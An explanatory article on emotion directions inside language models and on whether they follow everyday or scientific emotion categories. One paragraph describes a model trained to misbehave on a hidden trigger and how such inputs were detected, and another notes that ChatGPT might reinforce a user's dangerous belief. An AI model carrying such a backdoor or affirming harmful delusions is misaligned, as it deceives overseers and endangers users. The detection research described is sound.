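# How language models represent emotion concepts, and whether they track folk or scientific categories

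## The question, and how a model's internal directions are read

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into lists of numbers and compute their replies from them. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotion words. For example, one pattern grows stronger where a text concerns fear, and another where it concerns joy. Similar emotions have similar patterns, and the patterns are arranged roughly as people arrange emotion words, by how pleasant and how intense the emotion is. It is less clear what the patterns represent. They might follow the everyday categories of emotion that children learn with their language, the categories that scientists use in theories of emotion, or only regularities of wording and labelling in the text the model learned from.

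A user writes to a chatbot in an even tone, "I haven't slept for four days. Everything is fine." What would it mean for the model to represent this user as distressed?

This could simply reflect which words tend to appear together. "Haven't slept" appears near complaints of worry and exhaustion, and "everything is fine" often follows bad news. A model that had learned those associations could mark the message without relating it to anyone's condition.

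The model could instead be following what an ordinary English speaker would say about this person. A friend who got the message would probably not take "fine" at face value. Many friends would call the writer distressed, though some would say "exhausted" and keep "distressed" for people who are visibly upset. Distress in this sense, like anger, is a folk category, a grouping of states made by ordinary speakers of a language. Speakers learn such a category from examples and can apply it without a theory of what the examples have in common.

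A science of emotion might classify this case differently. A scientific category is a grouping used in a theory because it helps explain and predict. An example is core affect, the continuous state of pleasantness and activation that, in one theory, underlies every labelled emotion. Such a category may cut across everyday emotion words, and theorists dispute whether "fear" or "distress" names one at all. The sleepless user shows how much the everyday and scientific groupings can differ. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) bases the finding in its title on historical studies of extreme sleep loss, because researchers now consider it unethical to keep people awake for more than 48 hours. But a person moving toward psychosis may feel very good. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes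 a user who enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock because he realised, after two nights awake, that he is invincible. The company conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might even reinforce the idea. This user's state would rate as pleasant despite the high clinical risk.

Most datasets for emotion recognition pair texts with labels from hired readers, who see the text but never meet the writer. A model could become good at predicting those labels and still miss what the writer felt. Readers might well label the sleepless user's text "neutral", for example. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured how much readers' labels differ from writers' own. They had 123 social media users upload 729 of their posts and mark, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral", whatever they believed each post expressed. Six readers, drawn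 from a larger pool so that different posts had different readers, and five language models then labelled each post. Agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa). On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, other readers 0.28 and the language models 0.40. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and with 28 labels to choose from nobody would agree perfectly. The writers also marked what they thought a post expressed, so even their own labels don't directly record what they felt.

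For most messages, the four answers are the same. If a user writes "I'm terrified and I can't stop crying", the vocabulary, the friend, the scientist and the hired reader all lead to the same answer, so a model that followed any one of them would appear to follow them all. Finding out which one a model follows requires messages on which they differ. Developers have a practical interest in the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that taught the default model to recognise distress better. Whether such an update succeeds depends on which of the four answers is used to define distress.

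### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Slept" may be a single token, while a rare word takes several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, which are successive stages of computation. In the transformer, the design behind today's leading chatbots, a layer does not replace the list but adds to it. One part of the layer (attention) brings in information from other tokens, and another part (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the result at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, write the running total at layer $\ell$ as

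$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

The list $h_\ell$ for one token at one layer is an activation. A message of twelve tokens in a model of sixty layers produces 720 activations, and each may hold thousands of numbers. The activation at "fine" can depend on every token to its left, including "four days", so in the later layers it may carry information about the whole message, not just the word "fine".

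Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. The thousands of numbers in an activation fix a point in a space nobody can picture, but the same arithmetic works there. A direction in this space is a fixed proportion among the numbers, for instance three units of the first for every two of the third. To say that a concept is a direction is to claim that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation lies along it, and that pushing an activation along it changes the model's behaviour to match. Researchers look for directions rather than single numbers because one number often responds to several unrelated concepts.

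The claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis, has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, as stated in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is that some features are approximately directions, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are. Barez and colleagues find broad support for the weak version and list many counterexamples to the strong one. Work on emotion directions needs only the weak version, provided that emotions are among the concepts for which it holds.

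### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have just three numbers. A researcher feeds it two stories about frightened people and gets the activations (5, 6, 2) and (3, 6, 4), which average to (4, 6, 3). She does the same with stories about sadness and joy.

| Texts | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Fear stories | (4, 6, 3) |
| Sadness stories | (2, 6, −1) |
| Joy stories | (−3, 6, 1) |
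| All three emotions | (1, 6, 1) |

The second number is 6 in every row. It presumably has to do with the texts being stories, and it carries no information about which emotion they describe. Subtracting the overall average removes it:

$$v_{\text{fear}} = (4, 6, 3) - (1, 6, 1) = (3, 0, 2).$$

This is the emotion vector for fear. To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activation by the vector, number by number, and adds up the products. A chat message about a lift stuck between floors has the activation (3, 2, 2) and scores 3×3 + 0×2 + 2×2 = 13. An uneventful story with the activation (0, 6, 0) scores 0. (Strictly, a projection also divides by the length of the vector, here about 3.6, but this rescales every score equally.) If she had skipped the subtraction and used the raw fear average (4, 6, 3), the lift message would have scored 30 and the uneventful story 36, just because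 it is a story.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) applied the same subtraction to genres of fiction and got a fantasy vector that pointed to words such as "enchanted" and "mystical". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did the same for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The fear vector depends on choices that aren't evident from its name, including which other emotions go into the average. If the researcher replaces the joy stories with anger stories that average (3, 6, 1), the overall average becomes (3, 6, 1) and the fear vector becomes (1, 0, 2). The first number, which was high for the unpleasant emotions and low for joy, is now much smaller in the fear vector. The new vector distinguishes fear from other unpleasant emotions, whereas the earlier one also distinguished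 unpleasant emotions from pleasant ones.

The choice of stories also affects the vector. Suppose that the frightening ones mostly happened at night, and that the third number responds to darkness. A contented description of a walk under the stars, with the activation (0, 2, 5), then scores 10 on the original vector, not far below the stuck lift. The calculation returns a vector whether or not the stories isolate the intended emotion, and the researcher chooses its name. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that a direction recovered from a limited set of contrasting texts may pick up other factors that occur alongside the intended one.

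### What a probe shows and what steering shows

The scoring just described is a simple probe. More often, researchers train the probe by fitting a small classifier to separate the activations of texts labelled "fear" from the rest. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the method's shortcomings, and *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when their main task does not need them. A probe may also succeed because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. Researchers usually check for this by training it again on random labels and comparing the results. If a probe reaches 90% on fear and 85% on random labels, its success on fear is weak evidence that the activations encode fear.

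Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model trained to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appeared in its input. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction from contrasting pairs of texts that need not relate to the trigger. In one such pair, a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous was answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. Projection onto this direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing gives 50%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two kinds of activation lie so far apart that many directions separate them, so the high score doesn't show that this direction represents danger. This hardly matters for detecting triggered inputs, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the direction represents.

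Steering goes the other way. The researcher takes an activation $h$, adds a multiple of the vector, and lets the remaining layers compute from the altered list:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v .$$

In the example, a recipe with the activation (0, 2, 1) has a fear score of 2. Adding the fear vector once gives (3, 2, 3) and a score of 15. The score rises by arithmetic alone, so the experiment tests whether the model's continuation of the recipe becomes anxious. If it consistently does, that is evidence that the direction influences behaviour. A probe alone cannot provide this evidence.

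Researchers can also remove a direction from an activation and see whether the model's behavior changes. Removing the fear component from the stuck-lift activation leaves (0, 2, 0), with a score of 0. A change in behavior suggests that the model was using the information, but no change doesn't show that it wasn't, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere.

Steering gives only limited evidence of what a direction represents. Barez and colleagues discuss a well-known direction that makes models refuse or comply with requests, and caution that its success does not show that it is the only form of the model's representation of refusal, or the whole of it. The direction that best detects a concept may also differ from the one that best changes behaviour. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that the same directions often work for both, but describes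 a case in which the two differ greatly.

Suppose a probe for distress gives a high reading on the sleepless user's message, and steering along the same direction makes the model's reply gentler and more likely to mention a doctor. The information is then present in the model, and the direction affects its replies. But the direction could represent what a friend would see in the message, or a medical risk, or it could just track a reader's likely label or the kind of wording that tends to come before consoling answers. Each of these possibilities predicts both results. Testing better-chosen messages can rule out some of them. Deciding among the rest is partly a philosophical matter, because it depends on what makes a concept refer to one thing and not to another that usually accompanies it.

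### Having a concept of fear and being afraid

A novelist can write a convincing account of panic without being afraid. She has the concept of fear, so she can recognise the situations, expressions and behaviour that the word covers, and she knows that her frightened character will check the lock twice. Being afraid is a state of the person, and in humans it usually brings a faster heartbeat, hormonal changes and a feeling. On most views, a baby can be in this state long before it has any concept of fear.

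Emotion vectors are evidence about a model's concepts of emotions. The score of 13 for the stuck lift concerns a text about someone in a lift, and gives little reason to infer that the model itself was frightened. A model steered along a fear vector may write as a frightened person does, but a novelist can also do this without being frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues distinguish the semantic concept of an emotion from its expression, its bodily basis and the experience of it. They claim only that the model represents such concepts and that these influence its behaviour.

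The model's concept may not be the one the researcher's word suggests. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and they add that it need not correspond to any category people have named. A vector built from stories about fear will be labeled "fear", but the model's own grouping might match the English word, a category in some theory of emotion, or neither.

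## Everyday emotion categories and the categories of emotion science

Most English speakers, when asked to name an emotion, will say love, joy, anger, sadness or fear. Few begin with boredom, though many would accept it as an emotion if someone suggested it. For a long time psychologists tried to settle such cases by defining emotion with a list of features that every emotion has and nothing else does, but no proposal won general agreement.

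### How ordinary speakers sort emotions

Fehr's *Prototype categorization of emotion*, a thesis from the University of British Columbia, tested whether people categorise emotions without using a definition. On the prototype view, people organise a category around its clearest examples, and other cases belong to it to the degree that they resemble those examples. A robin, for instance, is a much clearer example of a bird than a penguin is.

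In one of Fehr's studies, people read the names of 20 emotions and said what general kind of thing each was. They answered "emotion" more often for typical examples than for atypical ones. In another, people listed attributes of the 20 emotions, and Fehr scored each emotion by the attributes it shared with the others. If people listed a racing heart under fear, anger and excitement, for example, it would raise all three scores. Typical emotions scored higher. Fehr concluded that people can use the concept of emotion in an orderly way without being able to define it. In a 1984 article reporting seven studies, she and the psychologist James Russell argued that membership in the category is a matter of degree and that no sharp boundary separates emotions from other states.

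The same holds within a single emotion. Russell and Fehr (1994), in *Fuzzy Concepts in a Fuzzy Hierarchy*, had people rate fury, jealousy, annoyance and other states as possible kinds of anger. Some were better examples than others, and there was no clear border. The kinds also did not nest strictly within anger. Someone can count jealousy as a kind of anger and still describe a person as jealous but not angry, whereas every spaniel is a dog.

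The best-known classification of English emotion words comes from Phillip Shaver and colleagues (1987), who had students sort 135 words into groups by similarity and built a tree from the results. The bottom level has 25 sets of near-synonyms. The middle level has love, joy, anger, sadness, fear and perhaps surprise, and the top level separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. They called the middle level basic because it holds the distinctions that people find most useful in everyday talk, which is a claim about concepts. A theorist who calls fear a basic emotion usually means that people evolved to have it, and that could be false even if every speaker found the word "fear" indispensable.

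Shaver and colleagues also worked out a script for each of five emotions, meaning its typical sequence of causes, feelings and actions. Bonar and Lindquist, in *The Brain and Emotion*, describe the picture of anger common in many Western cultures, with a furrowed brow, reddened face, clenched fists and an urge to hit someone. They add that real cases vary enormously. Ordinary speakers use the same word for anger at a stranger, at their own child and at the opposing team, although the three differ in expression, bodily change and behaviour.

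These findings are about English, and other languages may group emotions differently. In *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language*, Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison (1999) looked for words for Shaver's 25 sets in a sample of the world's languages. They inferred that most languages add the sets in roughly the same order, starting with anger and guilt, followed in a second stage by sets such as adoration, alarm, amusement and depression.

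Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) made a much larger comparison, using a different method, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*. They searched 2,474 spoken languages for colexification, where one word covers two concepts. Suppose one language has a single word for grief and regret, and another has a single word for grief and anxiety. Grief then seems closer in meaning to regret in the first language and to anxiety in the second. They counted such overlaps to build a network of emotion concepts for each language family, then compared the networks. Concepticon's catalogue entry for the data, *Concept list Jackson 2019 24*, lists 24 emotion concepts and 20 major families.

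The networks differed significantly between language families. Families that are geographically closer had more similar networks, which suggests that contact between peoples shapes how they group emotions. But in every family, the networks divided emotions mainly by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and physiological activation. The method is limited because a shared word doesn't prove that speakers miss the difference between its meanings. English speakers, for example, use "funny" for both amusing and strange things but rarely confuse the two.

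Folk emotion categories differ between languages, so there is no single set for a language model to learn. English and Persian, for example, each have their own set, but the categories in both have fuzzy borders and tend to separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Frye and Lindquist review findings that emotion words help people acquire and use their culture's emotion categories throughout life.

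### The categories that theories of emotion use

A folk category may or may not be useful to a science. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists reclassified them as mammals because they share ancestry and much else with other mammals. Russell (2003) argued that psychologists should examine each folk concept in the same way, since intuitive ideas about the mind "need not be wrong, but they need not be right either". Theorists disagree about how many everyday emotion categories are useful to science.

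Theorists of **basic emotions** are the most sympathetic to everyday emotion categories. On Paul Ekman's account, each basic emotion has an affect program, a mechanism that produces a characteristic facial expression and bodily response together. His successors broadly agree on anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, but dispute other candidates. Each basic emotion is a family of states, so anger includes annoyance and frustration. Jaak Panksepp, who studied the brains of other mammals, also thought of basic emotions as systems inherited through evolution, but his list was seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. It omits disgust and includes several states that few English speakers would mention if asked for an emotion.

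**Appraisal theorists** start from how a person evaluates a situation. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth (1985) asked people to recall and rate emotional experiences, and described the differences with six dimensions: pleasantness, effort, certainty, attention, responsibility and control by circumstances. Guilt and anger are both unpleasant, but people who feel guilty hold themselves responsible, while people who feel angry usually hold someone else responsible. People who feel afraid are uncertain what will happen. Klaus Scherer holds that some profiles of appraisals recur often enough to get an everyday name, such as "anger", and he calls these modal emotions. Many other profiles have no name. Scherer and colleagues also developed a questionnaire to describe emotion words, which covers more than appraisals. *Dimensions and Clusters of Aesthetic Emotions* explains that the short version has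 68 features, nearly all of which fall under feelings, bodily reactions, expression, behaviour tendencies and evaluations of the event.

Russell's own theory starts from **core affect**, which varies continuously rather than falling into discrete categories. He had earlier placed emotion words around a circle in the plane of pleasantness and activation. Terror and rage are both very unpleasant and very activated, so core affect alone barely separates them. In Russell's view, they differ in the rest of the episode, such as what the person thinks is happening and what she does about it.

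Lisa Feldman Barrett, who worked with Russell on core affect, later developed the **theory of constructed emotion**. Barrett thinks that a mind groups physically different episodes into one emotion category because the grouping serves some purpose. Weeds are a similar category, because they are plants that someone doesn't want in a particular place and no botanical trait defines them. In her view, episodes of anger and the bodily changes in them are real, but they are all anger only because they are grouped together. Since people learn their groupings from their culture, constructionists expect emotion categories to vary across languages.

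Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies how animals respond to danger, thinks the word "fear" is used for two different things. One is a response in which brain circuits detect a threat and set off freezing, a faster heartbeat and stress hormones, possibly without any conscious feeling. The other is the feeling of being afraid, which depends on further processes that make a person aware of being in danger. LeDoux would keep the word "fear" for the feeling. In his view, a rat that freezes has shown a threat response, but freezing isn't enough to establish whether the rat feels anything.

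The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in a 1997 book that "emotion" covers several different kinds of thing. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind*, he restated the claim by comparing emotion to jade. Jewellers sell two minerals as jade, jadeite and nephrite, but geologists need a separate account of each. Similarly, "emotion" covers affect programs, "socially sustained pretences" (roughly, behaviour that follows a social script but that people treat as involuntary) and other, more specific kinds of state. Griffiths applied the point to some individual emotions too, arguing that "anger" may cover several things that each need their own theory.

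### Barrett's argument against natural kinds

The dispute turned into a largely empirical one with Barrett's *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006). A natural kind is a grouping that exists whether or not anyone notices it, so that scientists discover it and don't invent it. Gold is the usual example. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anger is a natural kind only if its instances share a distinctive cluster of measurable properties, or a common cause that makes them all anger.
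2. If they share a cluster of properties, then expression, bodily change, behaviour and reported feeling should rise and fall together, in a pattern that differs from that of fear or sadness.
3. Measurements mostly fail to show this.
4. If they share a cause that other emotions lack, the separate causes should be visible in the structure of people's responses, or as separate circuits in the brain.
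5. Measurements mostly fail to show this either.

Barrett concludes that the natural-kind view is no longer scientifically useful and that researchers are wrong to take it for granted. Her review was deliberately one-sided: she collected evidence that might refute the idea of basic emotions because several reviews supporting it already existed.

For step 3, Barrett reports studies that measured two or three kinds of response at once. The correlations were generally modest, absent or negative, with some exceptions. One study found strong links between facial behaviour and reported feeling for amusement and sadness, with effect sizes of .73 and .74, and another found links of .34 to .52 for anger and sadness. But the corresponding figures for general pleasantness and intensity were higher, at .76 to .90. Researchers who expected better agreement suggest that people hide their expressions for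 social reasons, that heart rate and facial muscles change at different speeds, and that a film clip in a laboratory doesn't make anyone very angry. Barrett grants that any of these explanations may be right, but she thinks it equally plausible that the clusters don't exist.

The evidence for step 5 is more varied. People who report much sadness tend to report much fear as well, so much so that a scale built to measure one negative emotion often measures little that scales for the others miss. Barrett argues that this overlap reflects how people feel and not just how they use words. Her evidence is three studies in which the structure of a person's emotion vocabulary was only weakly to moderately related to how that person used the words to report feelings (correlations of .13 for valence and .32 for arousal). If she is right, the structure of emotion words is a poor guide to the structure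 of emotions, in people as much as in a model.

The best support for the natural-kind view comes from faces. In one meta-analysis, people identified the emotion in faces from another culture 58% of the time on average, well above chance, with a range from 43% for contempt to 79% for happiness. But these studies mostly used posed faces and a short list of labels, and agreement falls when people supply their own words or judge spontaneous expressions. The emotion people see in a face may also differ from the one the person feels. For example, people smile when they are embarrassed or deferential. Studies that record facial muscle activity have mostly failed to find a separate pattern for each emotion, though studies in which trained observers code visible movements have had more success. Children don't seem to start with the adult categories either. Babies between four and seven months old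 who told happy faces from angry ones did so by whether the teeth were showing, and two-year-olds use a few words such as "happy" and "sad" for everything pleasant or unpleasant. Children reach the full adult set at about five.

An animal's defensive behaviour depends on how close the threat is. A rat that notices a distant predator carries on cautiously, but it freezes when the predator comes closer, and jumps, flees or fights when the predator strikes. Each behaviour needs a different bodily state, so if all of them count as fear, fear has no single bodily state.

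The fourth step is the weakest. Barrett notes that psychologists generally assume that the structure of responses mirrors the structure of their causes. The two can differ. For example, influenza and the common cold have overlapping symptoms, so a researcher with only a symptom checklist might find one dimension of feeling ill, even though different viruses cause them. Therefore, if researchers can't separate anger from fear using questionnaires and heart rates, that is weaker evidence against separate causes than against separate clusters of responses. Findings from studies that look for the causes in the brain matter more.

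### Later evidence from bodies and brains

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, including Barrett, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and similar functions, to compare two hypotheses. The fingerprint hypothesis is that each emotion has a bodily pattern that identifies it, even though the pattern varies a little from case to case. The population hypothesis is that an emotion such as anger is a collection of varied cases, and the bodily changes in each case suit what the person is doing or about to do.

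Bodily activity increased on 59.4% of the measures across emotion categories, but the pattern of increases didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another. For 54% of the effects, a moderate to substantial share of the variability (roughly 30% or more) came from real differences between studies rather than chance. How researchers induced the emotion, such as with films or imagined scenes, explained little of this variability. Siegel and colleagues also point to two earlier experiments that used identical films and music. Each found bodily patterns that distinguished the emotions, but the patterns didn't match across the two experiments.

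The brain evidence is more divided. Lindquist, Wager, Kober and colleagues (2012) analysed the existing imaging studies and found little evidence that particular emotions are consistently located in particular regions. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (2017), the 2012 analysis compared each small area's activity during one emotion with the average for the others, and every area that responded to one basic emotion also responded to at least one more. An earlier analysis by Vytal and Hamann (2010) had supported distinct patterns for basic emotions, so the result depends partly on the method.

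Looking for a brain region for each emotion may be the wrong test, since an emotion could correspond to a pattern spread across the whole brain. In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Wager and colleagues (2015) trained a statistical model on 148 studies and could tell which of five emotions a study had induced 66% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Siegel and colleagues argue that such a pattern is a statistical summary that need not occur in any actual case, just as no family has 3.13 members, the average for American middle-class families in 2014. A classifier can identify anger if each case is closer to the anger summary than to the others, so its success is weaker evidence for basic emotions than it may seem.

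Another difficulty is that a classifier can learn to recover emotion labels even if researchers who began with the measurements and no labels would have found different groups. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers start with the categories, choose films or scenarios that should evoke the clearest cases of each, and train a classifier to recover the labels. Its success shows that the chosen cases differ. The same article compared analyses with and without labels on data about the brain, the body and reported experience, and the groups found without labels corresponded poorly to the emotion labels. A similar limitation applies to emotion vectors computed from labelled stories.

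Two studies looked for patterns in bodily data without first sorting the data by emotion. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020), people wore sensors in daily life and described their feelings whenever their heart activity changed sharply without movement. The number and kind of recurring bodily patterns differed from person to person, as did the emotion words that went with them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each emotion has a distinct bodily fingerprint. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) gives that idea slight support. Its method could have detected a given bodily state during any of five emotional film clips, yet the states clustered more in some emotions' clips than in others. However, all participants saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue or other order effects could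 have contributed. The sample was also limited to healthy older adults, mostly highly educated and white.

Some researchers now study the components of emotion directly. *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling* (2023) scanned people watching films and used ratings on 32 features like those in Scherer's questionnaire. Participants also picked the dominant emotion in short excerpts, and their choice didn't always match the emotion the whole clip was chosen to evoke. A clip or story labelled "fear" may also contain relief and anger.

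### What the critics of Barrett defend

Defenders of basic emotions partly dispute the evidence. Robert Levenson, a psychophysiologist, holds that laboratory methods are often too weak to produce a real emotion, and expects the fingerprints to appear when the emotion is strong. Siegel and colleagues object that such explanations make the theory hard to refute, because any variation can count as noise. Heather Lench and colleagues (2011) analysed emotion experiments and concluded that discrete emotions produce specific changes in thought, behaviour and physiology. In *The Hundred-Year Emotion War*, Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues (2013) replied that the analysis showed differences between emotions, but not that each emotion changes these things in its own direction. They added that constructionists expect differences too.

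In *Core Affect Natural Affective Kinds*, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino agrees with Barrett that the everyday emotion categories aren't natural kinds, but he argues that core affect isn't one either. The unpleasantness of nausea and that of grief may have different causes and effects, so what scientists learn about one may not hold for the other. He thinks the everyday categories and core affect both need to be split into narrower ones. In *How to Define Emotions Scientifically*, he argues that a scientific category should be uniform enough that findings about the cases studied extend to those not yet studied. "Anger" as English speakers use it is too varied for this, but a narrower category within it might qualify if scientists revise the boundaries heavily and stop expecting them to match the word.

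In *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, Scarantino and Griffiths apply this to the older research programme. They argue that "anger" and "fear" are basic concepts in people's thinking but don't pick out biologically basic emotions. Some forms of anger and fear may still be biologically basic. A driver who flinches as a lorry swerves towards her may be in a biologically basic state. Her worry about her pension isn't one, though she would call both fear.

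The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barrett herself cites evidence that defensive, offensive and predatory attack in animals have different neural circuits. Scarantino could count defensive attack as one of the narrow kinds he is looking for, and Barrett could accept that it has its own circuit while denying that the circuit is the essence of anger or fear. They would still disagree about whether to look for kinds among discrete emotions or whether more general processes explain more. Part of the disagreement may also be about the term "natural kind". Taylor, writing in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that philosophers and psychologists have used it for two quite different theoretical purposes, often without separating them, and that the notion suits only one.

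Barrett, Scarantino and Griffiths do agree that the word "anger", as English speakers use it, is unlikely to match a category in a finished science. If that is correct, a language model couldn't follow the everyday category and the scientific one equally well in every case.

### What each position predicts about a system trained on text

These theories are about people and animals, so findings about a language model could not refute them. But we can ask how a model would sort cases if it had learned a given theory's categories. Correct answers to exam questions about core affect wouldn't show that it had, because a model trained on psychology textbooks may describe Russell's theory correctly while sorting its users' messages in some other way.

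Many results would fit nearly every position. If a system represents joy far from grief and fear near anxiety, the core-affect theorist would expect that, but so would anyone who thinks the system has learned only everyday vocabulary, since Jackson and colleagues found that valence and activation help structure emotion vocabulary in every language family they studied. Similarly, the basic-emotion theorist expects a separate vector for anger, but the constructionist can treat that vector as an average over varied cases.

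Like the case of the sleepless user, the cases in the table are useful because everyday and scientific categories differ on them. A hiker leaps back from a stick that looks like a snake, and a shopkeeper lies awake for weeks over a tax inspection. English speakers would call both fear, but Scarantino, Griffiths and LeDoux all have reasons to separate them. A man curses the rain for spoiling his picnic. English speakers would say he is angry, but his case only partly fits the usual appraisal profile for anger because nobody is responsible for the weather.

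| Categories the system has learned | Distinctions it should draw | A result that would not decide the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday English | Sorts by the word speakers would choose, with clear and borderline cases. The hiker and the shopkeeper both go with fear, and the picnicker with anger. | Pleasant emotions lie far from unpleasant ones. Core affect and appraisal theory predict this too. |
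| Basic emotions | Has one pattern for each emotion on a short list, common to its mild and strong forms, with weaker divisions among emotions off the list. | A classifier tells anger from fear. Every position except core affect taken alone predicts this. |
| Appraisal profiles | Responds to changes in control, certainty, effort or responsibility even when the everyday word stays the same. The picnicker differs from a man whose neighbour spoiled the picnic. | Blaming oneself and blaming someone else come apart. The words "guilt" and "anger" already mark this. |
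| Core affect | Places cases by pleasantness and activation alone. Fear and anger fall together when they match on both. | Emotion words form a rough circle. Everyday vocabulary could produce this by itself. |
| Constructed emotion | Varies widely within anger according to the situation and the person's goal, and groups cases differently in different languages. | An average vector for anger works on new texts. Basic-emotion theory predicts this too. |
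| LeDoux's separation | Keeps threat responses apart from feeling afraid, including in texts where only one of them occurs. | A typical horror story scores high on fear. It usually describes both. |
| Narrower kinds (Griffiths, Scarantino) | Splits fear and anger along lines that ordinary words don't mark. The hiker and the shopkeeper fall into different groups. | There is some variation within fear. Constructionists expect this, and English already has "panic" and "dread". |

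## Emotion vectors: how they are found, what activates them and what they change

The current method for finding a model's emotion concepts grew out of work on a simpler distinction, between positive and negative text. Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that language models represent sentiment along a direction, that moving activations along it changes the output, and that context such as negation affects this representation. Zou and colleagues (2023) looked briefly at several separate emotions and used the directions they found to change how often a model refused requests. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger study of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several researchers have since tried to repeat it.

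### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words, from "afraid" to "worthless". The list includes "sleepy", "stubborn" and "safe", which many English speakers would hesitate to call emotions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they were studying, write paragraph-long stories about a character who feels each one. It wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, which made 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the model had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings.

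They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations. In each story they skipped the first 49 tokens, because the character's emotion might not be clear yet, and averaged the rest. Call this average $\bar h_s$ for story $s$, and let $S_e$ be the set of stories for emotion $e$. The next step is the subtraction from the worked example, with 171 emotions instead of three:

$$m_e = \frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s \in S_e} \bar h_s , \qquad u_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'} .$$

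The last step uses emotionally neutral dialogues, in which a person asks an assistant about code, history or office work and neither shows any feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ along which activations on these dialogues vary most (their principal components), and kept enough of them to account for half the variation. They removed these directions from each vector:

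$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k .$$

In the worked example, the third number responded to darkness, so a contented walk under the stars scored 10 on fear. Suppose the neutral texts vary mainly in the third number, because some of them mention night. Removing that direction from the fear vector changes it from (3, 0, 2) to (3, 0, 0). The starlit walk now scores 0, and the stuck lift still scores 9.

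This works only for features that vary in neutral text, and emotional fiction has its own conventions. In the sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues print, characters wipe their hands on their jeans when they are nervous, guilty or desperate. This gesture would not appear in neutral dialogue, so it could remain in the vectors. The researchers accept that some such confounds probably remain, and report that their main findings hold without the last step. The procedure gives one vector per emotion at every layer, and most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

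### What the vectors respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues scored a large collection of documents and chats on each vector, and the highest-scoring passages illustrated the matching emotion. They also wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. One user has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice ("desperate"), and another's dog died that morning ("sad"). They measured the vectors at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and the intended ones generally scored high.

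The score on the "loving" vector also rose for all 12 messages, including one that a user sent while someone was breaking into their flat. That user was presumably not feeling loving, so the score at this token doesn't simply describe the user. It probably reflects the sympathetic reply the model is about to give.

Giving the right emotion a high score may also not require a language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried the same task with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Barenholtz represented each story as the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order. Anthropic had not released the full set of stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that another model had written about 12 emotions under the same instructions. Emotion vectors built from these averages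 identified the emotion of new stories 41–51% of the time, depending on the set of word vectors, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Using the static vectors for the 12 emotion words instead, without building anything from stories, gave 28–33%.

Barenholtz argues that banning the word "desperate" from a story still leaves the words that usually appear with it. A story about a man who has lost his job, been left by his wife and now faces arrest contains many such words. Sorting these stories correctly is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned more than which words appear together.

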